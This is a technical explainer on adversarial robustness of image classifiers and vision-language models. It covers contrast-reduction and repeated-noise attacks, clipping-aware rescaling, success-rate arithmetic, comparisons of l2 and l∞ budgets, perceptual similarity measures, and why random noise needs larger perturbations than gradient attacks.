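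The second defence is a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes in brightness across an image and keeps the fine detail. Contrast reduction multiplies every frequency except the image's average brightness by the same factor, 1 − η, although the paper proposes the filter on the grounds that the attack mostly alters the slow changes. The filter can remove the shift in average brightness, but the detail it keeps stays just as faint unless the defender also rescales it.

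### How much do current models depend on contrast?

Rauber and colleagues describe the attack as a probe of a model's robustness to contrast reduction. Corruption benchmarks also test this robustness, but they apply preset changes such as blur, noise and reduced contrast to all test images and record the accuracy, whereas the attack searches for an error on each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the benchmark format in 2019 with ImageNet-C.

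*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It applied 42 kinds of image change at three severities, including separate increases and decreases in contrast, and seven changes without severity levels, such as flipping the image. The main comparison covers nine open-weight models from four families. One of its two tests uses 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image. The models answered 85% to 91% of these correctly when the images were unaltered.

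Even the strongest contrast reduction in the benchmark lowered the models' MMBench accuracy less, on average, than turning the image upside down. Of the 42 changes at their highest severity, only upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur lowered it more than the flip did. A strong reduction in brightness, which resembles fading to black, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. A mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1 points, although the picture looked far less damaged.

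Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are much more sensitive to spatial changes than to changes in tone. This fits with how contrast reduction fades an image but leaves every shape in place. However, they set the severity levels separately for each kind of change, so the comparison doesn't show which does more damage at an equal l2 budget.

Inverting the colours lowered scores on MMBench by 10.1 points. In the contrast formula, inversion corresponds to η = 2, which keeps the image's original contrast but swaps light and dark. The models may depend more on which parts of an image are lighter than on how much lighter they are. Inversion also changes every hue, though, so questions about colour could account for part of the drop. On the second test, MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning, inversion lowered scores by only 1.4 points.

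More answers can change than a small drop in accuracy suggests. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers became correct, while the models' confidence became less reliable. They chose 849 questions on which corruption tended to change the answers of three small models, so their results overstate how often corruption changes answers to ordinary questions.

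An attack's success rate does not count wrong answers that become correct. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and fading the images turns 50 of those correct answers into errors but corrects 40 earlier mistakes. Accuracy on a corruption benchmark would fall from 90% to 89%, while the attack's success rate would be 5.6% (50 of 900).

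## How does a repeated noise attack work, and what do the repeats add?

Unlike contrast reduction, random noise gives a new picture each time, so an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again with the same budget.

### The loop

With an l2 budget ε, a repeated noise attack takes these steps:

1. Query the model on the clean image, and stop if the label is already wrong.
2. Draw a random number for every pixel value. Together these form the noise u.
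3. Rescale the noise to the budget: δ = ε · u/‖u‖₂.
4. Add δ to the original image and clip every pixel to the valid range.
5. Query the model's label for the noisy image.
6. Keep the image if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, until the attack has used all n draws.

Foolbox sets n to 100 by default and lets the user switch off the first step. Every draw starts from the original image, so a hundred draws do not add up to a larger perturbation.

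The library has three basic versions. Repeated additive Gaussian noise (RAG) draws the values in step 2 from a normal distribution, and repeated additive uniform noise (RAU) draws them evenly from a fixed range around zero. Both have an l2 budget. The third version uses uniform noise with an l∞ budget, so step 3 makes the largest change to any pixel equal to ε. Pixels then change by about half of ε on average.

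Foolbox has no Gaussian noise attack for l∞, and such an attack would change most pixels by much less than the allowed ε. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian values is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. Scaling the noise so that this value equals ε would leave a root-mean-square change of only 0.27ε per pixel, compared with 0.58ε for uniform noise.

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation can use a search instead. One search in Foolbox blends the image with random noise in small steps until the label changes, and by default it tries 1,000 noise directions. The Boundary Attack uses this search to find its starting image.

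### Why Gaussian and uniform noise behave almost alike

On images with hundreds of pixels, the two l2 versions should succeed about equally often. If the model's score is roughly linear near the image, with weight wᵢ on pixel i, the noise changes the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all pixels. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, independent random terms is close to normally distributed, whatever their distribution. Rescaling gives the pixels an average squared change of ε²/d in both versions, so the change in the score has the same standard deviation, ε‖w‖₂/√d.

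Dividing the noise by its length barely changes its shape, because the length varies little between draws. With 784 pixels, the length typically varies by 2.5% for Gaussian noise and 1.6% for uniform noise.

Uniform and Gaussian noise do differ in single pixels. With an l2 budget of 2 on MNIST, both have a standard deviation of 0.071 per pixel, but uniform noise changes no pixel by much more than 0.12, while the largest Gaussian change is typically about 0.24. A model that relies on only a few pixels could respond differently to the two, because the central limit theorem requires many terms of comparable size.

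The difference between uniform and Gaussian noise can look larger in published comparisons that do not equalise the l2 length. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, tested a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a nominal noise radius of 0.08, the network kept the right label in 76.2% of cases under uniform noise and 61.9% under Gaussian noise.

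The difference in noise size probably explains most of this gap. If the Gaussian values have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the test clips them to ±0.08, their root-mean-square size is 0.057. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.1 has almost exactly the same root-mean-square size, and the network kept the right label in 61.7% of cases at that radius.

### What clipping takes away

The clipping in step 4 can leave the perturbation shorter than the budget allows. In an image with only black and white pixels, about half of the noise values would make a white pixel brighter or a black pixel darker, and clipping removes those changes entirely. This roughly halves the squared length of the perturbation, so its length falls to about √0.5 ε, or 71% of the budget. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so an attack with a budget of 2 produces a perturbation with a length of only about 1.4. Clipping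 doesn't affect a mid-grey pixel unless its noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction.

Clipping also pushes the noise towards grey. On a black and white image, clipped noise can only lighten black pixels and darken white ones, as contrast reduction does. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the direction of mid-grey is close to 0 without clipping, but about 0.56 for clipped Gaussian noise. A clipped Gaussian perturbation with an l2 length of 2 therefore moves an MNIST digit about 1.1 towards grey, the same distance as removing 8% of its contrast. For clipped uniform noise the cosine is about 0.61, so clipping reintroduces a small difference between Gaussian and uniform noise.

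The l∞ version keeps nearly all of its nominal size because hundreds of pixels can still move inward, and at least one of them usually changes by nearly ε.

### Restoring the intended size

Multiplying the noise by a larger number makes up for the loss, but it also causes more clipping. The 2017 version of Foolbox handled this with a binary search for the right multiplier. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, replaced the search with an exact calculation. They look for the multiplier s that satisfies

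‖clip(x + su) − x‖₂ = ε

Let rᵢ be the room that pixel i has in the direction of its noise. This is 1 − xᵢ if the noise brightens the pixel and xᵢ if it darkens it. The squared change to the pixel after clipping is the smaller of s²uᵢ² and rᵢ². As s² grows, this quantity rises in a straight line until the pixel reaches black or white, and then it stays constant. The total over all pixels therefore consists of straight segments, and the algorithm can solve for s² directly:

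1. For each pixel, compute the value of s² at which it runs out of room, rᵢ²/uᵢ².
2. Sort these values.
3. Compute the total squared change at each one.
4. Find the segment on which the total reaches ε², solve for s² on that segment, and take the square root.

For the four-pixel image (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9), the noise u = (1, −1, 1, 3) and a budget of 0.2, ordinary rescaling gives the perturbation (0.058, −0.058, 0.058, 0.173). The fourth pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, so clipping shortens the perturbation to a length of 0.14. In the exact calculation, which scales u by s before clipping, the fourth pixel contributes 0.01 to the squared length once it is white, and the other three contribute s² each. Solving 0.01 + 3s² = 0.04 gives s = 0.1, so the perturbation becomes (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose length is exactly 0.2.

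The calculation uses only the image and the noise, so it needs no model queries. It has no solution if every pixel reaches the limit of its valid range before the squared changes add up to ε². For a mid-grey image of MNIST size, that happens at any l2 budget above 14.

Foolbox offers both ordinary and clipping-aware versions of its two l2 noise attacks. On MNIST, "repeated Gaussian noise with ε = 2" can therefore mean an actual perturbation of about 1.4 or exactly 2, so a paper should state which version it used.

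Clipping can also make a perturbation larger if the clean input lies outside the permitted range. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) scaled speech recordings to a root-mean-square amplitude of about 1, added faint noise, and clipped the result to between −1 and 1. Clipping cut off the peaks of the speech, so the total change was about 270 times as large as the noise. They recommend reporting any processing that follows the noise. Clipping could also enlarge the perturbation in an image test if the pixel bounds were wrong.

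### How much a hundred draws help

Let p be the probability that a single draw fools the model on a given image. The draws are independent, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the four-pixel example, where p is 3/16, ten draws succeed with probability 87%. The table gives the result for smaller values of p.

| p | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
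|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each draw succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n draws succeeds is at most n times p, so a hundred draws raise the chance of success by at most a factor of a hundred. The gain is much larger when p is 1% than when it is 0.01%, where an attacker needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance. At the perturbation sizes where gradient attacks succeed, p is usually tiny because a random direction rarely lines up with the gradient.

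A failed attack gives only a rough upper limit on p. If p were 3%, a hundred draws would all fail about 5% of the time, so a hundred failures are fair evidence that p is below 3%, but they don't show whether p is 0.1% or zero.

Researchers measure a very small p with methods designed for rare events. The guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists several, including adaptive multi-level splitting. In this method, the tester draws many noisy images, keeps those closest to being misclassified, draws new samples near them, and repeats. If the tester keeps half the samples each round and takes twenty rounds to reach misclassified images, p is about one in a million. Ranking the images requires the model's scores, so an attacker who sees only labels can't use this method.

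### From one image to a test set

Some images are much easier to fool than others, so the expected success rate on N correctly classified images is the average of the formula over those images:

success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Putting the average p into the formula overestimates the success rate unless every image has the same p or the attack uses only one draw, because extra draws help less and less on images that are already easy to fool. If p is 10% for ten images out of a hundred and zero for the other ninety, the average is 1%, and the formula predicts a success rate of 63% after a hundred draws. But the attack can fool only ten of the images, so the true rate is 10%.

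Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the error can be on a real network. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, their normally trained ResNet-18 had an average p of 2.4% on the images it classified correctly. From that average, the shortcut predicts that a hundred draws would fool the network on 91% of those images. But p was at most 1% for 89.8% of the images, at most 5% for 93.5%, and at most 10% for 95.0%. These counts imply that the true success rate is between 9% and 67%.

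All these figures leave out images that the model misclassifies without noise. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier code for the threshold counts appeared to include such images, which they corrected. The Foolbox attack also counts an already misclassified image as a success at step 1, so a tester has to remove those images before computing the success rate.

### Worst of n and average accuracy

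A random corruption test usually measures average accuracy over its noisy images, while a repeated noise attack counts an image as a failure if the model misclassifies it under any of n noise draws. The two measures agree when n is 1 but can differ widely when n is larger.

Suppose that model A has a p of 2% on every image, while model B always fails on 2% of the images and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 98% under noise. After a hundred draws per image, the attack has fooled A on 87% of the images and B on 2%. Even if B always failed on 5% of the images, it would do far better than A under the attack, although its average accuracy would be lower.

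In recent work on probabilistic robustness, Zhao separates the worst-case question of whether an adversarial example exists within the budget from the statistical question of how likely a random perturbation is to be adversarial. He considers the statistical question more practical when nobody is attacking the system. He also points out that a test can use random perturbations without measuring probabilistic robustness. Repeated noise is an example, because it draws at random but records only whether any draw worked. With unlimited draws, it would fool the model on every image whose p is above zero.

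*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between the average case and the worst case, because it requires a model to withstand most perturbations but not all. One such measure is the share of images for which p is at most 1%. The table compares this share with average accuracy under noise and accuracy under PGD for three of the ResNet-18 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform with a radius of 0.03.

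| Training | Average accuracy under noise | Images with p of at most 1% | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.6% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 99.1% | 94.9% | 0.05% |
| With PGD examples | 99.6% | 98.0% | 49.5% |

The two noise columns cover only images each network classifies correctly without noise, while the PGD column covers the whole test set. Training with noise improves both noise measures but gives almost no protection against PGD.

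A corruption benchmark that counts all test images would rank the networks differently. The normally trained network's accuracy falls from 94.9% on clean images to about 92.6% under noise. The network trained on PGD examples falls from 83.8% to about 83.5%, so its accuracy under noise is lower even though noise changes fewer of its correct answers.

The choice of measure also affects how developers train a model. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, define probabilistic robustness as 1 − p and train networks to increase it. Their method samples adversarial images and gives less weight to those with the highest loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training trains on the worst perturbation it can find.

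A tester can get both measures from one experiment by running all hundred draws on every image and counting how many fool the model. The average count gives the accuracy under noise, and the share of images with at least one successful draw gives the attack's success rate. Stopping at the first success uses fewer queries, but the tester then can't calculate the average count.

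## When do two attacks with the same budget change an image equally?

Two attacks with the same ε are comparable only if both measure it in the same norm. On an MNIST digit, an l2 budget of 2 allows a change of about 0.07 per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly, while an l∞ budget of 2 allows any image, because no pixel can change by more than 1.

### Converting between the norms

If no pixel changes by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², and d of them add up to at most dε². The sum of squares is also at least as large as the biggest square in it. Taking square roots gives

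‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

An FGSM step reaches the upper limit on length, ε√d, because it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Uniform noise has a length of about ε√(d/3), or 58% of the FGSM step's, because the average square of a number drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε is ε²/3. BIM and PGD perturbations in l∞ can't be longer than the FGSM step, and they are shorter if some pixels stop or reverse direction before changing by the full ε.

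The table gives the l2 length of a sign step and of uniform noise before clipping.

| l∞ budget | MNIST, sign step | MNIST, uniform noise | CIFAR-10, sign step | CIFAR-10, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 9.6 |

Dividing an l2 budget by √d (28 for MNIST and 55.4 for CIFAR-10) gives the l∞ change when the budget is spread evenly over all values. An l2 budget of 2 comes to 0.036 per value on CIFAR-10, about half the MNIST figure. But an l2 attack could also spend that budget on turning four black MNIST pixels completely white, an l∞ change of 1.

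The l2 length also grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 permits an l2 length of up to 12.2. That is seven times the CIFAR-10 figure for the same change per value, so an l2 budget chosen for one dataset allows a different change per value on a dataset with images of another size.

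Pixel scales vary too. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) scales pixels from 0 to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but from 0 to 255 on ImageNet, so readers have to divide the ImageNet distances by 255 before comparing them with the others.

### Why l∞ attacks look stronger at the same ε

Every perturbation within an l2 budget of ε is also within an l∞ budget of ε. The best possible l∞ attack therefore does at least as well as the best possible l2 attack at the same ε on any model.

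The one-step gains in loss, ε‖g‖₁ for l∞ and ε‖g‖₂ for l2, show how large the advantage can be. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the l∞ gain is about 0.8√d times the l2 gain, which is 22 times on MNIST and 44 times on CIFAR-10. Reducing the l∞ budget to ε/√d gives both perturbations the same l2 length, and the l∞ step then gains only about 0.8 times as much as the l2 step. This ratio is at most 1 for any gradient, because the l2 step gives the largest one-step gain for a given l2 length.

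In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) ran Foolbox's attacks against LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, using the same values of ε for the l2 and l∞ norms. They mainly studied hardware that multiplies approximately, but they also tested a version with exact multipliers. They concluded that networks are more robust to l2 attacks than to l∞ attacks.

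Their own results suggest the opposite at comparable l2 lengths. The table shows the exact network's accuracy, which is 98% on clean images. The lengths in brackets are upper limits before clipping.

| Attack | l2, ε = 2 (2.0) | l∞, ε = 0.05 (1.4) | l∞, ε = 0.10 (2.8) | l∞, ε = 0.15 (4.2) | l∞, ε = 0.20 (5.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 89% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 77% |
| BIM | 69% | 97% | 93% | 77% | 54% |
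| PGD | 81% | 97% | 93% | 80% | 59% |

The l2 form of FGM lowers accuracy to 89% with a perturbation whose l2 length is at most 2. The l∞ form needs a budget of 0.15 to reach the same accuracy, and that budget permits a length of 4.2. If clipping cancelled the change to half of the pixels, the l∞ perturbation would still have a length of about 3. The pattern is nearly the same for PGD, and l∞ BIM needs a budget above 0.15 to match l2 BIM. The l∞ attacks lower accuracy more at equal ε largely because their budget permits more total change.

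The same caution applies to noise. Uniform noise with an l2 budget of 2 left the exact network's accuracy at 98%, while uniform noise with an l∞ budget of 1 cut it to about 48%. Before clipping, the l∞ noise has an l2 length of about 16, eight times that of the l2 noise.

### Which comparisons are fair

The simplest fair comparison gives both attacks the same ε in the same norm. Foolbox's fixed-size contrast reduction and Gaussian noise have only l2 versions, so comparing them with FGM, BIM and PGD requires running those three in l2 as well. In l∞, comparing PGD with uniform noise is fair because both have the same limit on each pixel, even though the noise uses less of that limit and so has a smaller l2 norm.

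To measure how much a perturbation's direction matters, a tester should compare attacks at the same l2 length after clipping. On MNIST, clipping shortens ordinary l2 noise but not contrast reduction, so the tester should use the clipping-aware version of the noise. To compare contrast reduction with l∞ PGD, the tester can measure the l2 length of each finished PGD perturbation and use it as the budget for contrast reduction on the same image.

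*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) matches perturbations this way in the ℓ1 norm. It pairs gradient perturbations that cap the change to each pixel with uncapped ones of nearly the same measured length, and reports the remaining difference in length.

Testers can also compare the smallest perturbations that succeed, which Rauber and colleagues call the most comparable measure of robustness. They then don't need to choose a budget, but they still need to choose a norm. The 2017 version of Rauber and colleagues' library could report the mean squared distance, which is the squared l2 length divided by d. An MNIST perturbation with an l2 length of 2 has a mean squared distance of 0.005. For a single image, this distance ranks perturbations in the same order as the l2 norm, but averaging it over many images gives large perturbations more weight than averaging the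 l2 norm does.

Even within one norm, comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead. Wu and colleagues plotted success rate against l2 distance on CIFAR-10 for BIM and the momentum iterative attack, a variant of BIM that carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The curves cross near a success rate of 100%, with the momentum attack doing better at smaller distances and BIM at larger ones. Two papers that tested different budgets could therefore correctly report opposite rankings.

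Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the area under each curve over a stated range of distances. The range matters because extending it can change which attack ranks first. They also fit smooth curves through a limited number of points, and some of their simpler fits went below 0% or above 100%. Joining the points with straight lines avoids that.

Rauber and colleagues ask users to report the library version, the input images, the attacks, any settings changed from the defaults, the criterion for success and the distance measure. The version matters because even a minor release can change benchmark results.

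### Equal length, different appearance

Papers usually limit the norm of the change so that people won't notice it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of those did so because other papers had.

Sen and colleagues tested how well norms match what people see, using data from 42 participants. Each person looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a perturbation step by step until the change was just noticeable. One perturbation came from PGD, and another moved every colour value towards mid-grey by the same number of brightness levels. The second resembles contrast reduction, except that contrast reduction moves values in proportion to their distance from grey.

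With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, people noticed the PGD perturbation on the macaw at a median l2 length of 4.1, and the move towards grey at 17.3. These lengths are root-mean-square changes of about 2 and 8.5 brightness levels. At equal l2 length, the PGD perturbation was therefore much easier to see.

Using another norm wouldn't solve the problem. On the panda, people noticed a shift towards grey at a median of 9.5 levels when it covered the whole image, but at 6 levels when it covered only a central square. Shifting the whole image by 8 levels is a larger change in every norm than shifting the square by 6, yet it was less noticeable. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur. Of the measures they tried, the 3-norm, which sums the cubes of the changes, fitted people's judgements best, but it still varied a lot. They used only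 three photographs, and participants could look back at the original at any time, which a person checking real inputs might not be able to do.

People can notice a change to an image and still recognise the object. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people recognised objects easily over a wide range of contrast. The paper's explanation is that human vision adjusts to the contrast in each part of a scene. Halving the contrast of an MNIST digit is a change of l2 length 7, larger than a sign step with an l∞ budget of 0.2, yet the digit remains easy to read. In the 2017 study, moderate uniform noise also affected people's recognition only slightly, although it sharply reduced the accuracy of the three networks.

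### How visible is an l∞ budget of 8/255?

Studies of the same l∞ budget have found very different detection rates. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Participants did poorly with the smallest budgets but identified most perturbed images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest 8/255 may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack.

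In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people identified only 27.4% of the images that one attack had perturbed by up to 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka used different images and attacks. Their participants also saw clean and perturbed versions of the same photographs, which probably made the changes easier to spot.

The 2026 paper also compared four attacks with the same l∞ budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The average had to be 50%, because all 40 images were perturbed and participants had to select half of them. The percentages therefore show which attacks were more visible, but not how often a person would detect them in normal use.

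### Do perceptual measures work better?

Researchers increasingly report two other measures alongside the norm. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of the two images, and LPIPS compares a neural network's internal representations of them. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

*RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both at three l∞ budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its attack with two harmless edits.

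| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG copy | 0.006 | not listed here |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | 0.074 | lower than for the attack below |
| Attack on vision-language models, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| *RAID*, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| *RAID*, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| *RAID*, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack on vision-language models changes an image about as much as cropping two pixels does. Pixel norms, by contrast, can be large for a slight rotation or shift that people can hardly see, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out.

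SSIM also helps explain why fading and noise look different, because fading lowers it most in detailed areas and noise lowers it most in smooth areas such as sky. With the usual constants, removing half the contrast from a detailed patch with a mid-grey average and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an SSIM of about 0.80, while adding noise with a root-mean-square size of 8/255 gives about 0.99. In a smooth patch with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.02, the same contrast reduction gives about 0.93 and the same noise gives about 0.63.

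The evidence that these measures match human judgement is mixed. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how visible several kinds of attack were to people, including l2 and l∞ attacks. Sen and colleagues, who did not test LPIPS, found that neither SSIM nor distances in the last hidden layer of an image classifier matched their participants' judgements. They had used the same classifier to compute the PGD perturbations, which may explain why its distances were so large for PGD. *RAID* does not claim that its images are imperceptible, since a low score shows only that the measured distortion is small.

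## Why does random noise need a larger perturbation than a gradient attack?

A model's label for an image changes when the image crosses the decision boundary. A gradient attack moves the image towards the nearest part of that boundary, while a random perturbation of the same length moves it almost entirely parallel to the boundary. The more pixels an image has, the smaller the share of the random perturbation that moves it towards the boundary, so the noise has to be larger to change the label.

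### One draw against a flat boundary

A linear model has a flat decision boundary. Let r be the l2 distance from the image to this boundary. The gradient points along the shortest route to it, so a gradient attack needs a perturbation of length r.

A random perturbation of length ε brings the image closer only through its component in that one direction. Its squared length splits among d directions at right angles to one another, and each gets ε²/d on average. The component towards the boundary is therefore about

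εZ/√d

where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The label changes if this component reaches r, so the noise needs a length of about r√d/Z. In half of all draws Z is negative, and the noise moves the image away from the boundary.

In the original four-pixel example, r is 0.095 and the perturbation has length 0.2, so noise succeeds when Z is at least 0.95. That happens in 17% of draws, close to the true rate of three in sixteen (about 19%). With four pixels, √d is only 2, so noise is a reasonable attack.

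An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √d is 28. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1.5 and the l2 budget is 2. A gradient attack succeeds within this budget, but noise succeeds only if Z is at least 21. A standard normal Z exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws.

The normal approximation is poor that far into the tail, but Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound that holds there. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius ε around the image, it crosses a flat boundary with probability at most

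½(1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2)

For the MNIST example, this is about 10⁻¹⁴¹. At a fixed ratio of r to ε, the bound falls exponentially as the number of pixels grows.

### How little more draws help

An attacker who draws noise repeatedly needs only the largest Z among the draws to be big enough. The table shows the expected largest Z and the corresponding noise length as a multiple of r.

| Draws | Expected largest Z | Length needed, MNIST | Length needed, CIFAR-10 |
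|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 18r | 36r |
| 100 | 2.5 | 11r | 22r |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.3r | 14r |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.8r | 11r |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 shortens the required noise by only about a third, because the largest Z grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If the boundary is at a distance of 1.5, an attack on MNIST with 100 draws needs noise of length 17, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.6 per pixel before clipping.

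### The gap in l∞

With an l∞ budget of ε, the sign step changes a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the list of weights. Uniform noise changes each pixel by ε/√3 in root mean square, so the resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3. The sign step therefore changes the score by √3‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times that standard deviation.

If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, this is about 1.38√d, or 39 standard deviations on MNIST and 77 on CIFAR-10. A hundred draws of noise then need a budget about 15 times as large as the sign step's on MNIST and 31 times as large on CIFAR-10. Both ratios are higher than in l2, mainly because uniform noise changes most pixels by well under the budget.

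The l∞ gap also depends on how the model distributes its weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, give the extreme case of a model that uses a single pixel, where ‖w‖₁ equals ‖w‖₂. If the budget is twice the change in that pixel needed to alter the classification, a quarter of all random draws succeed, however large the image is. Gaussian noise with an l2 budget is equally likely to point in any direction, so the √d factor still applies to this model.

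### The linear theorem

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved the √d gap for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). They measured robustness to noise as the greatest length at which random perturbations change the label in at most a fraction q of draws. For q below 1/12, this length is between r√d/√(2 ln(2/q)) and r√d/√(1 − 12q).

One example uses square images that contain a single bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class and darker in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness separates the classes perfectly without detecting the line's orientation. With 2,500 pixels and q at 1%, the theorem gives a gap of at least a factor of 15. The formula r√d/Z gives a factor of about 21, because Z exceeds 2.33 in 1% of draws.

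They also trained support vector machines, a type of classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. On images scaled to an l2 length of 1, the linear version had an average adversarial distance of 0.08 and withstood noise of length 0.97 at q = 1%. The ratio is about 12, close to the predicted 28/2.33. Second- and third-degree polynomial versions, which have curved boundaries, had ratios almost as large, at 11.3 and 10.5.

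### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attacks that are partly random. Suppose an attacker draws m random noise patterns and may mix them in whatever proportions work best. The possible mixtures form a random m-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation in that subspace has a length of about

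√(d/m) · r

because the subspace contains only about m/d of the gradient's squared length. With m = 1, the factor is √d, as for pure noise. With m = d, the attacker can use any perturbation and needs only r. An attacker who can mix patterns from just 1% of the dimensions needs 10r.

The best mixture of a hundred patterns needs a length of about √d · r/10, compared with about √d · r/2.5 for the best single pattern among them. But finding that mixture takes information about the boundary that repeated noise does not collect.

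The theorem holds with high probability and up to constant factors, which are close to 1 when m is above about 250 but much looser when m is 1.

A second theorem extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries bend only slightly. To measure the bending, the paper finds the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point, and takes the smallest such radius, R, over all points and both sides. The condition is

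R ≥ 5C · r · d/m

where C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and on the required certainty. When it holds, the required length stays within constant factors of √(d/m) · r.

The factor d/m comes from the sideways movement. A random perturbation travels about √(d/m) · r before it reaches the boundary, nearly all of it sideways. Over a sideways distance L, a boundary with radius R bends by about L²/(2R), which here is r²d/(2Rm). For this bend to be small compared with r, R must be much larger than rd/(2m).

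This condition is strict for pure noise, since with m = 1 on CIFAR-10, R must be more than 15,000 times r. But it applies separately to the boundary between the image's class and each nearby class, so sharp corners where several classes meet don't violate it.

### Tests on deep networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images each. The table shows the measured length divided by √(d/m) · r, so a value of 1 matches the prediction exactly.

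| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The averages agree closely with the theory, but even the smallest subspaces have about 8 dimensions on MNIST, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on ImageNet, so the results are weaker evidence about a single random direction. The curvature estimated from two-dimensional slices of the boundary satisfied the theory's condition at m = d/1000, which is also far from m = 1 on ImageNet.

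For each of 200 ImageNet images, Franceschi and colleagues measured how large random noise had to be for VGG-19 to misclassify 1.5% of the noisy copies. Their formula for this size, whose one constant they had fitted to a linear MNIST classifier, accurately predicted the results in every norm they tried. It also predicted that rounding pixel values, which acts much like uniform noise, would rarely change a label, and most images did keep their label when encoded with as few as 3 bits.

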